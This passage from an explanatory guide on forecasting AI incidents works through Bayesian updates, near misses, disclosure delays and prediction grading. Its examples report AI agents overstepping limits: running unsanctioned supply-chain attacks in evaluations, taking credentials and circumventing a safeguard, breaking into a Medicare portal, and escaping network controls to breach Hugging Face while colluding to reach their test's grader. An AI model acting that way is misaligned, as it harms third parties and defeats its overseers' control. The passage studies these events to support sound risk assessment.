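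Most second reports partly depend on the first. For example, two teams may use the same test scenarios or the same grading software. Suppose there were a 50% chance that the second team's method reproduced the first team's result, and that otherwise it tested independently. Two adverse reports would then raise the forecast to 20.3%. A forecaster can't usually measure the overlap, but 18.8% (for a copy) and 22.6% (for an independent report) are useful limits, provided that the second report is either partly copied or independent.

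### Possible updates must average out to the starting value

If the testers had instead published a clean report, the forecast would have fallen to 7.2%. A clean report has a probability of 0.25 if the example prediction is true and 0.50 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5.

Before the report comes out, the forecaster can work out how likely each result is. The chance of an adverse report is 53.35%, and the chance of a clean one is 46.65%. Weighting the two possible forecasts by those chances gives

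$$0.5335 \times 18.8\% + 0.4665 \times 7.2\% = 13.4\%$$

The average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each report is, has to equal the starting probability. Of the 10,000 imagined cases, 1,340 end in a $10 million incident. An adverse report comes in 1,005 of those and a clean one in the other 335, so dividing the cases by report leaves the total at 1,340.

Forecasters can check one another's plans by comparing the current forecast with the average of the planned forecasts, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose someone intends to raise the forecast to 18.8% after an adverse report but leave it at 13.4% after a clean one, because "a clean test doesn't prove anything". The weighted average is 16.3%. Either the forecaster already believes 16.3% and should register it now, or a clean report must lower the forecast. Someone who plans only to raise the forecast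 has probably not considered how often the test would come back clean if the danger were real.

The constraint applies to the average revision, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each revision is, so upward and downward revisions need not be equally large or equally common. For a rare event, most honest updates may be small steps down, with an occasional large step up. A few revisions aren't enough to tell whether a forecaster whose probabilities rise year after year was unlucky or predicted badly from the start.

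The possible results also need to cover everything that could happen, and no two can overlap. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* puts a similar condition on the possible pieces of virtual evidence and argues that, if they meet it, the expected value of learning from them can't be negative. Here, using only "adverse" and "clean" as the possible results assumes that the testers will publish whatever they find.

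### A test in simulation

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI reported that, in simulation, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants harmful code in software that other people's systems rely on.) According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

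To update the example prediction, the forecaster has to estimate how probable a result like AISI's would be if agents in ordinary use often exceeded their scope, and how probable it would be if they rarely did. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, and none of the reported percentages is either probability. The 29.2% isn't the chance that agents in ordinary use often exceed their scope, and dividing it by 6.3% only compares two models.

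Several features of the test make the second probability fairly high. AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity. Astra often asked for permission first, but it received only an automatic message that left the decision to it, and it sometimes treated this as a yes. A human supervisor might have refused. But Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI gave it stricter instructions that confined it to a list of local systems.

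AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation, since a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently. It isn't obvious whether the model would behave better or worse. It might behave better because it suspects a test, or attack more freely because it thinks nobody real will be hurt. If these doubts led a forecaster to raise P(E | not I) from 0.3 to 0.5, the report would move the example prediction to 16.1% instead of 18.8%.

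Running the simulation thousands more times would give a more precise figure for how often Astra attacks in it, but would not remove the doubts, because the simulated behaviour is itself an intermediate fact that can show only so much about ordinary use. Evidence from outside a simulation helps more. In a separate AISI cyber test that went wrong, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, though AISI attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and none to Astra.

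OpenAI's own tests, unlike AISI's, seem to show Astra overstepping less than Sol. The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation that recorded 34 flags of the more serious kind for Astra in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. The flagged actions included taking a service credential to read Slack messages and changing a script to get around a safeguard. These results don't contradict AISI's, because a model can overstep less in most tasks and more in the particular situation AISI built. OpenAI added in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

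Thirty-four flags in 54,218 tasks is about one in 1,600. Whether that counts as "often" depends on how many tasks are run. It would hardly matter to one office worker, but a company that ran a million such tasks could expect more than 600 flags. The intermediate fact needs a written definition as much as the prediction does, or the forecaster will be able to treat almost any result as support for it. Socket's article and Help Net Security's both cover the AISI evaluation, so they are two accounts of one test.

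A later AISI test bears on a different intermediate fact, namely whether agents can cause serious damage. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated, well-defended company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The agents had orders to break in, so the result is weak evidence about whether they would exceed their scope. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards, left the network without human defenders and, by accident, given the models an easier starting position than it intended.

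Evidence about two different intermediate facts can justify a larger update than two reports about the same fact. Schum (2013) used likelihood ratios to study redundancy, where items of evidence overlap, and synergy, where they are stronger together. Evidence of overstepping and evidence of capability could well be synergistic, since an agent does little harm unless it both oversteps its limits and is able to break into something.

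Suppose instead that a disaster happens exactly when both facts are true, and that each fact independently has a 50% chance of being true. There is one report on each fact, as accurate as the report in the main example. Taken alone, each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.71 for the disaster. Multiplying the two ratios gives 2.94, but the correct ratio for the pair is 3.37. Automatically discounting a second report can therefore be as wrong as counting it in full.

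### Choosing likelihood ratios that nobody can measure

A forecaster can't count how many worlds in which agents often overstep produced a report like AISI's, the way a surveyor can count how many leaking houses have damp ceilings. The four inputs therefore have to come from judgement, and a forecaster who chooses them after reading the report already knows which values would justify the answer they prefer.

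The remedy is to write down the likelihood ratios first. *Adams Conditioning and Likelihood Ratio Transfer Mediated Inference* (Bergstra, 2016) describes a legal procedure in which a forensic expert tells the court the likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence before confirming that the evidence is true. The court then revises its own belief. The expert never has to say how likely the defendant is to be guilty, and members of the court with different starting views can all use the same ratio.

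A forecaster can do the same when testers announce an evaluation in advance. Before the results are published, the forecaster divides the possible results into a few bands, such as attacks in under 1% of runs, 1% to 10%, and more than 10%, and registers how probable each band is if I is true and if it is false. The probabilities must add up to 100% in each case, which makes it hard to treat every result as alarming. When a report is unexpected, the forecaster can still describe the test to a colleague who hasn't seen the result and ask them to estimate the probabilities.

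Nobody knows the inputs precisely enough to justify single figures, either, so it is better to register a range for each input and check how much the forecast depends on it. The table starts from 13.4% and changes one input at a time, keeping the others at their original values. The ranges, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Input | Original value | Less favourable to H | More favourable to H |
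|---|---|---|---|
| P(I given H) | 0.9 | 0.7: 16.7% | 0.95: 19.3% |
| P(I given not H) | 0.4 | 0.6: 16.2% | 0.2: 22.5% |
| P(E given I) | 0.8 | 0.6: 17.4% | 0.95: 19.6% |
| P(E given not I) | 0.3 | 0.5: 16.1% | 0.1: 22.9% |
| All four together | | 13.6% | 34.2% |

The forecast is most sensitive to how often agents would overstep even if no $10 million incident followed, and to how often a test would look bad even if agents behaved well in ordinary use. These two rates are easy to neglect because a worrying report makes people think about how well it fits the worry. A forecaster with limited time should spend most of it looking for reasons the same report might have appeared even if the danger were absent.

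The last row is deliberately extreme, since all four inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction, but it shows why 18.8% shouldn't be treated as precise. If a plausible choice of inputs gives a ratio below 1, the forecaster can't be confident even of the direction of the update, and it is better to leave the forecast unchanged and record why.

The starting value can matter more than any of this. Suppose a forecaster began at 1.9%, the earlier calculation's estimate from comparable cases, and accepted every original input. After the same adverse report, that forecaster would end at 2.8%, despite agreeing completely with the forecaster at 18.8% about what the test showed.

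## What do near misses, silence and late disclosure tell a forecaster?

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

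If the same thing happened in 2027, it would be a near miss for the example prediction. OpenAI didn't intend the break-in and it affected a third party, but nobody has reported damage close to $10 million. A forecaster could take such an event as a sign that worse is coming, or that agents do little harm even when they exceed their limits. The forecaster would also have to know about it, and the public didn't hear of this break-in until September.

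### Warning or reassurance

Both readings can be right, because a near miss is evidence about two steps of the prediction. Each new break-in suggests that agents reach third parties more often than the forecaster thought. If the break-in does little damage, it also suggests that break-ins are less likely to lead to a large loss.

People tend to find near misses reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss, in which luck prevented failure. The near-miss manager got ratings similar to the successful one's, and both were rated clearly higher than the manager who failed. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer, but hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate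 of the probability of failure. A forecaster could therefore register a sensible probability and still act as though the danger had passed.

How people interpret the event matters too. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. *Close encounters* (Dillon) calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, and every near miss leaves some room for either interpretation.

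These experiments measured choices about risk, so they don't show which reading is more accurate in a given case. That depends on what prevented the harm. Tinsley and colleagues reserve the term "near miss" for good outcomes that depended on chance. An agent that broke into a system and happened to find nothing valuable was lucky, and the next one may not be. If a safeguard stopped the agent, the forecaster has learned something about that safeguard but not about others.

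### Five break-ins without a large loss

Suppose that five agents reached third parties' systems without permission in one year, and none caused $10 million of damage (the case is invented). Each break-in is a trial of the last step, from access to a large loss. For a chance rather than a yearly rate, the Jeffreys prior adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record. With no successes in five trials, the estimated chance that a break-in leads to a large loss is

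$$\frac{0 + 0.5}{5 + 1} = \frac{0.5}{6} \approx 8.3\%$$

In a similar year, the forecaster would expect 5 × 0.083 = 0.417 large losses. The Poisson model turns this into a probability of at least one:

$$1 - e^{-0.417} \approx 34\%$$

This treats the 8.3% as exact. Averaging over all the values that remain plausible after five harmless cases lowers the answer to about 27%.

Either figure is much higher than the 13.4% from counting three years without a qualifying incident. Both methods start with no large losses and add half an imaginary one. The direct count spreads that half over three years, which gives an average rate of 0.167 a year, while the near-miss calculation puts it among five cases from a single year, which gives 0.417.

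If there had been five harmless break-ins in each of the three years, the last step would have a probability of 0.5/16, or 3.1%, and the forecast would be 14.5%, which would close most of the gap. But if there were few break-ins in the earlier years, the higher forecast may partly reflect a real increase in agents' opportunities to do damage that the direct count doesn't measure.

The forecaster can't combine 13.4% and 34% as independent evidence, because the year with five near misses is one of the three quiet years, and both figures rest on the same absence of large losses. It's better to choose the calculation with the more believable assumptions and record the other next to it. The example prediction keeps its starting value of 13.4% here.

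Counting near misses is also of limited use to a forecaster. One harmless break-in in a year leads to a forecast of 22%, five to 34%, and a hundred to only 39%. Each new case adds to the number of break-ins but lowers the estimated chance that any one of them causes a large loss, and the two effects nearly cancel. To learn more, the forecaster needs to know how close each case came to causing a large loss.

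### How nuclear regulators measure a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The programme looks for events that could have led to core damage (serious damage to a reactor's fuel) and calculates how likely each one was to do so. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the steps.

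Nuclear plants must report certain events by law. A contractor checks each report against a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power, and screens out about 85%. If a remaining event needs detailed study, an analyst adjusts a risk model of that plant to match what happened, including which equipment failed, and uses it to calculate the chance that further failures would have led to core damage. The analyst also considers whether the crew could have recovered and tests the most uncertain assumptions. A second analyst reviews the work.

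The calculation depends on the kind of event. If something has already gone wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, the analyst calculates the probability of core damage given that event. If inspectors find a hidden fault, such as a backup generator that wouldn't have started, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event usually counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. An event at or above one in a thousand is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

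In June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant lost its main feedwater, which helps to carry heat away from the reactor, and an operator's mistake cut off the emergency supply as well. The crew restored the emergency supply and the core was not damaged, but the NRC put the probability of core damage at about one in a hundred.

Some precursors are far more dangerous than others. In NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), two of the 74 precursors from the past decade account for about 65% of the total risk. A forecaster who only counted precursors would weight all 74 equally.

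### What AI agents would need

Investigators could copy the programme only if companies were required to report near misses. Even the nuclear reporting system misses some. In 2024 the NRC received 165 reports, studied 24 of the events and found nine precursors. It found a tenth, a generator failure at the Waterford plant, without a report from the plant.

Investigators would also need a model of how an unauthorised action leads to damage, including what the agent could reach, which safeguards stood in its way and how often each one fails. Public records contain little of this information. Kumar and colleagues could not find out what happened to the safeguards in 390 of their registry's 487 records, and the level of tool access was unknown in all of them.

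A reactor has a known design, while companies connect agents to many different systems and often replace the underlying models. Unlike a broken pump, an agent may also keep trying after it meets an obstacle, as the one in the Medicare portal did. If an agent defeats one safeguard, it may be more likely to defeat the next, so multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates could badly understate the risk.

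The analyst must also decide which facts to hold fixed. The Medicare portal held aggregate statistics, so an intruder there probably had little chance of causing a $10 million loss. But if the analyst holds only the agent's behaviour fixed and imagines it in a payment system, the chance could be much higher. Either choice is reasonable, but a near-miss report should specify which one the analyst made. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, so the analyst would have to judge whether those safeguards would have stopped it.

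Even rough individual ratings could improve on a count. Suppose an analyst gave one of the five invented break-ins a 15% chance of ending in a large loss and the other four 0.5% each. The expected number of large losses in a similar year would be 0.17, and the chance of at least one would be about 16% rather than 34%. Nearly 90% of the risk would come from one case, so the company would also know where to look first.

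### What six quiet months are worth

Silence is also evidence. Suppose the example prediction stands at 18.8% on 1 January 2027, after the adverse test report, and nobody has announced a qualifying incident by 30 June. Here "incident" means one that would be publicly confirmed before the June 2028 deadline, because only such an incident would make the prediction come true.

At 18.8%, the chance of a year without an incident is 81.2%. If incidents occur at a constant rate, each half of the year has the same chance q of passing without one, and

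$$q^2 = 0.812, \quad \text{so} \quad q \approx 0.901$$

Each half of the year therefore has a 9.9% chance of at least one incident. If the public learned of every incident immediately, the forecast would fall to 9.9% after a first half with no incidents, because only the second half would remain. This fall comes entirely from the passage of time, since the forecaster would already have given 9.9% for July to December back in January.

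Now suppose an incident in the first half has only a 50% chance of being public by 30 June. The table shows outcomes for 10,000 imagined versions of 2027.

| | At the start | Still possible after six quiet months, immediate disclosure | Still possible after six quiet months, half disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident all year | 8,120 | 8,120 | 8,120 |
| Incident in the first half | 989 | 0 | 494 |
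| Incident only in the second half | 891 | 891 | 891 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,011 | 9,505 |
| **Chance of an incident** | **18.8%** | **9.9%** | **14.6%** |

In the last column, 494 + 891 = 1,385 of the 9,505 remaining cases contain an incident, or 14.6%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

$$P(\text{incident} \mid \text{silence}) = 1 - \frac{0.812}{1 - 0.5 \times 0.0989} \approx 14.6\%$$

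The slower the disclosure, the less six months of silence can lower the forecast. If no incident could become public within six months, the forecast would stay at 18.8%.

The forecast shouldn't reach zero at the end of 2027 either. Suppose 20% of first-half incidents and 50% of second-half incidents would still be secret by then. After a silent year, the prediction would still have about a 7.3% chance of coming true. That chance falls to zero only when the confirmation deadline passes on 30 June 2028.

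### How long the public waited in 2026

The Medicare break-in became public after 97 days. Documents that the government tabled in parliament, which Information Age used to build a timeline, show where the time went:

- The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review that it began after its agents' July breach of the AI company Hugging Face.
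- Another 29 days passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. It used an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours.
- The agency reported the incident to Australia's Signals Directorate on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it in New York on 23 September, which was already 24 September in Australia. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) carried the news the same day.

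More than half of the delay had passed before OpenAI documented the event. A law requiring companies to report incidents within a few days of discovery would not have shortened that part.

Two other developers' incidents took months to become public. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, from the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. Google confirmed the incident in September. Anthropic's tests had begun going wrong in April, although the Ukrainian report describes Google's incident as the first known case of its kind. The public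 can therefore learn of incidents in a different order from the one in which they happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | 23 September | OpenAI told the agency, and the prime minister announced it |
| Anthropic, misconfigured tests | From April | 30 July | Anthropic disclosed it |
| Google, security test | May | September | Google confirmed it |

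If every qualifying incident took 97 days to become public, only those before about 25 March would be known by 30 June. That period is 46% of the first half of the year, close to the 50% in the calculation above. A victim that lost $10 million would probably notice and sue, which could make disclosure faster. On the other hand, the table can't include incidents that are still secret, so the true delays are probably longer on average than the known ones.

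Long delays can happen even under an established reporting system. Because of an oversight, NRC staff did not identify a fiscal year 2023 event at a Missouri hospital as a possible "abnormal occurrence" until July 2025.

### When the reporter chooses what to publish

The earlier calculation assumed that testers publish whatever they find. A clean report then lowered the example prediction from 13.4% to 7.2%. Suppose instead that a company runs five independent tests and publishes one clean result, without mentioning the others. With the same invented inputs, the chance of at least one clean result is

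$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

if agents often exceed their scope, and

$$1 - 0.3^5 \approx 99.8\%$$

if they don't. A company could probably find a clean result to publish either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.81 instead of 0.5, and the prediction falls only to 11.2%. Before updating on a reassuring report, a forecaster should ask how many tests the company ran.

A missing report can be evidence of an adverse result. Suppose a company is known to have run one test, always publishes clean results and withholds half of its adverse ones. If no report appears, the result must have been adverse, and the prediction should rise to 18.8%, as it would after an adverse report. If there was only a 50% chance that the company ran the test, silence raises the prediction only to 14.5%.

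Forecasters rarely know a company's habits this precisely, but they can ask it to announce its tests in advance and commit to publishing every result. Without such a commitment, a company that discloses its failures can look more dangerous than one that keeps them secret. Kumar and colleagues warn that, in their registry, companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible, while successful safeguards seldom get reported. Their results also depend on a few prolific publishers. Among the records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involve actual harm, but this rises to 40% without the ten largest sources.

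Fewer reports can be a sign of worse safety. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied two decades of unmanned NASA flights and found that people were less likely to report near misses when the organisation put less emphasis on safety, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). A forecaster who saw fewer reports might conclude that the flights had become safer.

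Reports can also rise without any increase in incidents. After the Hugging Face breach drew public attention, OpenAI searched billions of past agent runs and found the June break-in. News of the break-in came out in September, adding to the number of reports that month but not the number of incidents. Counting incidents by the date they happened avoids this error, but the most recent months will always look safer than they were because some of their incidents have yet to be disclosed.

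Changes in the law can have a similar effect. Williams and Scurrell think published incident totals are severe underestimates, partly because the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 set high thresholds for mandatory reporting. Australia's government wants to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, the year the example prediction covers. If that legislation requires incidents to be reported, the number of Australian reports could jump.

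A forecaster can compare minor and severe incidents to judge whether reporting has improved or danger has grown. A lower reporting threshold should mainly add minor incidents, so a rise in severe incidents that the old rules already covered would be more worrying. The example prediction also depends on disclosure law because it requires public confirmation. A law requiring public disclosure of large losses would make the prediction more likely to come true even if agents caused no more of them. A law requiring confidential reports to a regulator would have this effect only if the regulator published what it learned.

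## When is a prediction confirmed, and when is it only better supported?

A prediction is confirmed when an event meets the criteria that the forecaster fixed in advance. It is only better supported when new evidence raises the probability someone assigns to it but those criteria remain unmet. An adverse test report raised the probability of the example prediction from 13.4% to 18.8%, but did not confirm it, because no agent had yet done $10 million of damage.

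A prediction at 95% is still open, and about one in twenty such predictions will fail even if the forecaster is calibrated. A prediction first given 5% can be confirmed overnight by an event that hardly anyone expected. That counts against the forecaster, who thought the event very unlikely, so "my prediction was confirmed" isn't always a boast. (Philosophers of science often say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis when it only makes it more probable. Here that is called strengthening.)

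### Four predictions and the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards that protect its public products.

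Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack.

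Suppose a forecaster registered four predictions on 1 January 2026, each about events in that year, with a deadline of 30 June 2027 for public confirmation. The forecaster reviews them on 31 August 2026, after both reports have come out. The predictions and their probabilities are invented.

| Prediction for 2026 | Probability on 1 January | Status on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in training or testing reaches the internet although its developer had blocked access | 40% | Confirmed |
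| An agent in training or testing enters a third party's systems without permission | 5% | Confirmed |
| An agent in training or testing does at least $10 million of direct damage to a third party | 0.5% | Strengthened, to 3% |
| An agent causes an incident because it has a lasting goal of harming people | 1% | Unchanged |

The internet prediction came true before the July attack. OpenAI dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, during a training run, and an internal team noticed instances of it that month. The public learned this much later, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered the missed signals on 26 August. The register should therefore record both when the event happened and when it was confirmed.

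The status of the break-in prediction changed in stages. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were involved. Between those dates, someone who suspected an AI test could have raised the prediction's probability but had no grounds to call it confirmed. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins during its own tests, which dated back to April, so the first qualifying event may have happened months earlier. The later disclosure doesn't change the prediction's status, because one event was enough to confirm it.

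The damage prediction is easy to misjudge because a large cost estimate exists. OpenAI used 3 million AI chip hours to investigate the breach. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports estimates from three infrastructure experts that this computing was worth $4 million to $15 million, with about $7 million a safe bet. But OpenAI was not a third party to its own test, and it may have taken the chips from other research rather than spending more. Hugging Face has not announced a loss on that scale, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how far the compromise extended.

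The forecaster might still see a 2% chance that a $10 million loss from the breach is discovered and a 1% chance that another test causes such a loss before the end of the year. Together, these would raise the forecast from 0.5% to about 3%.

The hostile-goal prediction depends on why the agents attacked. OpenAI said the agents acted without malicious intent and were trying to solve the test. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account agreed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The models tagged 97 agents as seeking access to the program that would grade their test, or information about it, and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' attempts.

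Those findings count against a hostile goal, but they don't rule one out. The investigators hadn't checked these classifications in detail or examined whether the agents would have done worse under other circumstances. Many agents also knew that the attack was outside their task, and some risked failing their own tests to help the others.

A forecaster could judge that, if some agents had hostile goals, such a breach would be twice as likely and the reported motives half as likely. Those ratios cancel out, and slightly different ratios would move the forecast up or down, so it is sensible to leave it at 1% and record why.

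### Why two forecasters can disagree about "strengthened"

Another forecaster might have started with a 60% chance of a break-in during testing and a 20% chance that such a break-in would cost a third party $10 million, which puts the damage prediction at 12%. If that forecaster agreed in August that 3% was now right, their estimate would have fallen from 12% to 3% after the same breach that raised the first forecaster's. They disagree about whether the prediction is better supported because they started from different beliefs, but both have to accept the judge's ruling on whether it is confirmed.

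The second forecaster's probability fell from 12% to 3%, mostly because eight months passed without a loss. If losses occur at a constant rate and become public at once, that alone would have lowered it to about 4.2%, and the breach accounts only for the rest. A prediction's status should depend on how its new probability compares with what the forecast would have been on the same day without the new evidence. Otherwise almost every open prediction with a deadline will look weaker towards the end of its period, including some that the evidence supports.

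### The AI 2027 tracker

People who follow many predictions often give each one a status. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years. *AI 2027 Tracker*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covers about a year of tracking 53 predictions from that scenario.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
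| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The author reported that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were "confirmed, ahead, or on track". That is correct, but 10 of the 27 were only on track. The same six counts can produce very different success rates:

| What counts as a success | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | All 53 predictions | 26% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | All 53 predictions | 51% |
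| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 44 that were testable | 61% |
| Confirmed | The 18 rated confirmed or behind | 78% |

Readers can calculate all of these because the author published every count. The tracker also has a page for each prediction, with the original claim, evidence on both sides and what would change its status. AI agents gather the evidence, and the author approves each change by hand.

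The tracker's weakness is that none of its six categories is for predictions that failed. *AI 2027* predicted that an AI model would score 85% on a set of programming problems by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, also reports this shortfall. The tracker gives it as the clearest example of a prediction running behind. "Behind" describes the trend well, but the prediction was wrong once its date passed and no model had reached 85%.

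Words like "vindicated" also obscure whether a prediction came true on time. *Checking in on AI-2027*, another post about the scenario, called its mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" because everything timed for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. A month's delay hardly matters to someone who wants to know where AI is heading, but it matters a great deal when checking calibration, because forecasters can hardly be wrong if they can always extend the deadline by another month.

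A 2026 scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum handles failure better. *Situational Awareness* grades an essay of the same name, whose author predicted in 2024 that AI would match human abilities across the board by 2027. It rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also registers what evidence would reverse each verdict, so readers can check any later change against those criteria.

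### Half credit in the State of AI Report

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year. It grades its own predictions as hits, partials or misses and publishes a reason for each verdict. A partial got the direction right but failed a specific condition, for example because a different company did what was predicted or a number fell short of the threshold. State of AI Report (2026) lists 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 predictions graded so far.

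The report gives two success rates, 48% for hits alone and 57% with half credit for partials. At least two other ways of counting are possible, and the choice matters most for the latest predictions, made in 2025, of which two were hits, five were partials and three were misses.

| Treatment of partials | All 69 predictions | The ten from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as misses | 48% | 20% |
| Count as half a hit | 57% | 45% |
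| Leave out | 59% | 40% |
| Count as hits | 67% | 70% |

If the forecasters had given each of the ten predictions a 45% chance, half credit would make them look perfectly calibrated. The strict count would show that they were far too confident, and the most generous count that they were too cautious. Half credit also makes the decline in their record look smaller. Before the latest ten, the strict rate was 53% and the half-credit rate was 59%. Adding that poor year lowered the strict rate by about five points and the half-credit rate by about two.

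The authors also publish the strict rate, and they don't change a miss to a hit if the event happens later. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019 and left it as a miss even though chips had become central to export controls by 2022.

An outcome that only partly matches a prediction can still be informative. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes the open forecast that an AI-led cyberattack will steal a closed model's complete weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If attackers took half the weights, anyone guarding such a model would want to know, but the prediction as written would still have failed.

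These success rates don't measure calibration without the probabilities that forecasters assigned to their predictions. A 48% success rate is excellent for events the forecasters considered unlikely and poor for events they considered nearly certain. The State of AI Report similarly says that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark for its predictions, which are mostly about unusual events.

### How likely, and how well supported

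A status records which way a probability has moved, but not how good the evidence is. Two organisations that advise governments use separate terms for likelihood and evidence quality.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines its likelihood terms as probability ranges, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The IPCC separately rates its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees. A finding can have both ratings, such as "likely" with medium confidence.

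US intelligence analysts follow a directive called ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015). It sets out seven bands of likelihood, from "remote" (1–5%) to "nearly certain" (95–99%). Analysts may also state how confident they are in the basis for a judgement, but they must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Someone who reads "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could easily remember only that the analysts were highly confident about an attack.

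The probability bands in ICD 203 are too wide to track revisions. "Very unlikely" covers anything from 5% to 20%, so the example prediction would have the same label at 13.4% and at 18.8%, and readers would not see the effect of the adverse report. A register should give the percentage even if it also uses the label.

The directive's rule about sentences did not end the confusion. NIU (2024), a critique from the National Intelligence University, notes that agencies agreed on three confidence levels but not on the criteria for them, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". It also calls probability and confidence "separate but not separable". Analysts can sensibly say with moderate confidence that one country will probably invade another, but not with low confidence that the invasion is almost certain, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

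One useful measure of the evidence behind a probability is how far the next event would move it. The example prediction's 13.4% comes from three years without an incident. Suppose someone forecasting a different kind of accident has 31 years of records containing four accidents. The same method, using the Jeffreys prior, gives 13.3% for the next year. If each forecaster then sees one event in the following year, the first forecast rises to 28.4% and the second only to 15.6%, a difference that a reader couldn't predict from the starting probabilities alone.

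In 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with using a percentage for the probability that a judgement was valid and a letter for the quality of its sources. The agency later dropped the experiment, but the format is simple, and a register could copy it if it defined each letter. An A might mean that the operator and the victim have both confirmed a claim, a B that only one of them has, and a C that the claim rests on someone's interpretation. The July break-in would be an A because OpenAI and Hugging Face both confirmed it. The agents' motives would be a C because everyone who describes them is interpreting the agents' records.

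Kumar and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence separately from the outcome in their registry. They rate 457 records as high-confidence and 30 as medium, whether or not anyone suffered harm. ICD 203 requires analysts to explain how a new judgement differs from earlier ones and, where appropriate, to name indicators that would change it. Both practices would suit a register of predictions.

### Should a forecaster use intermediate labels at all?

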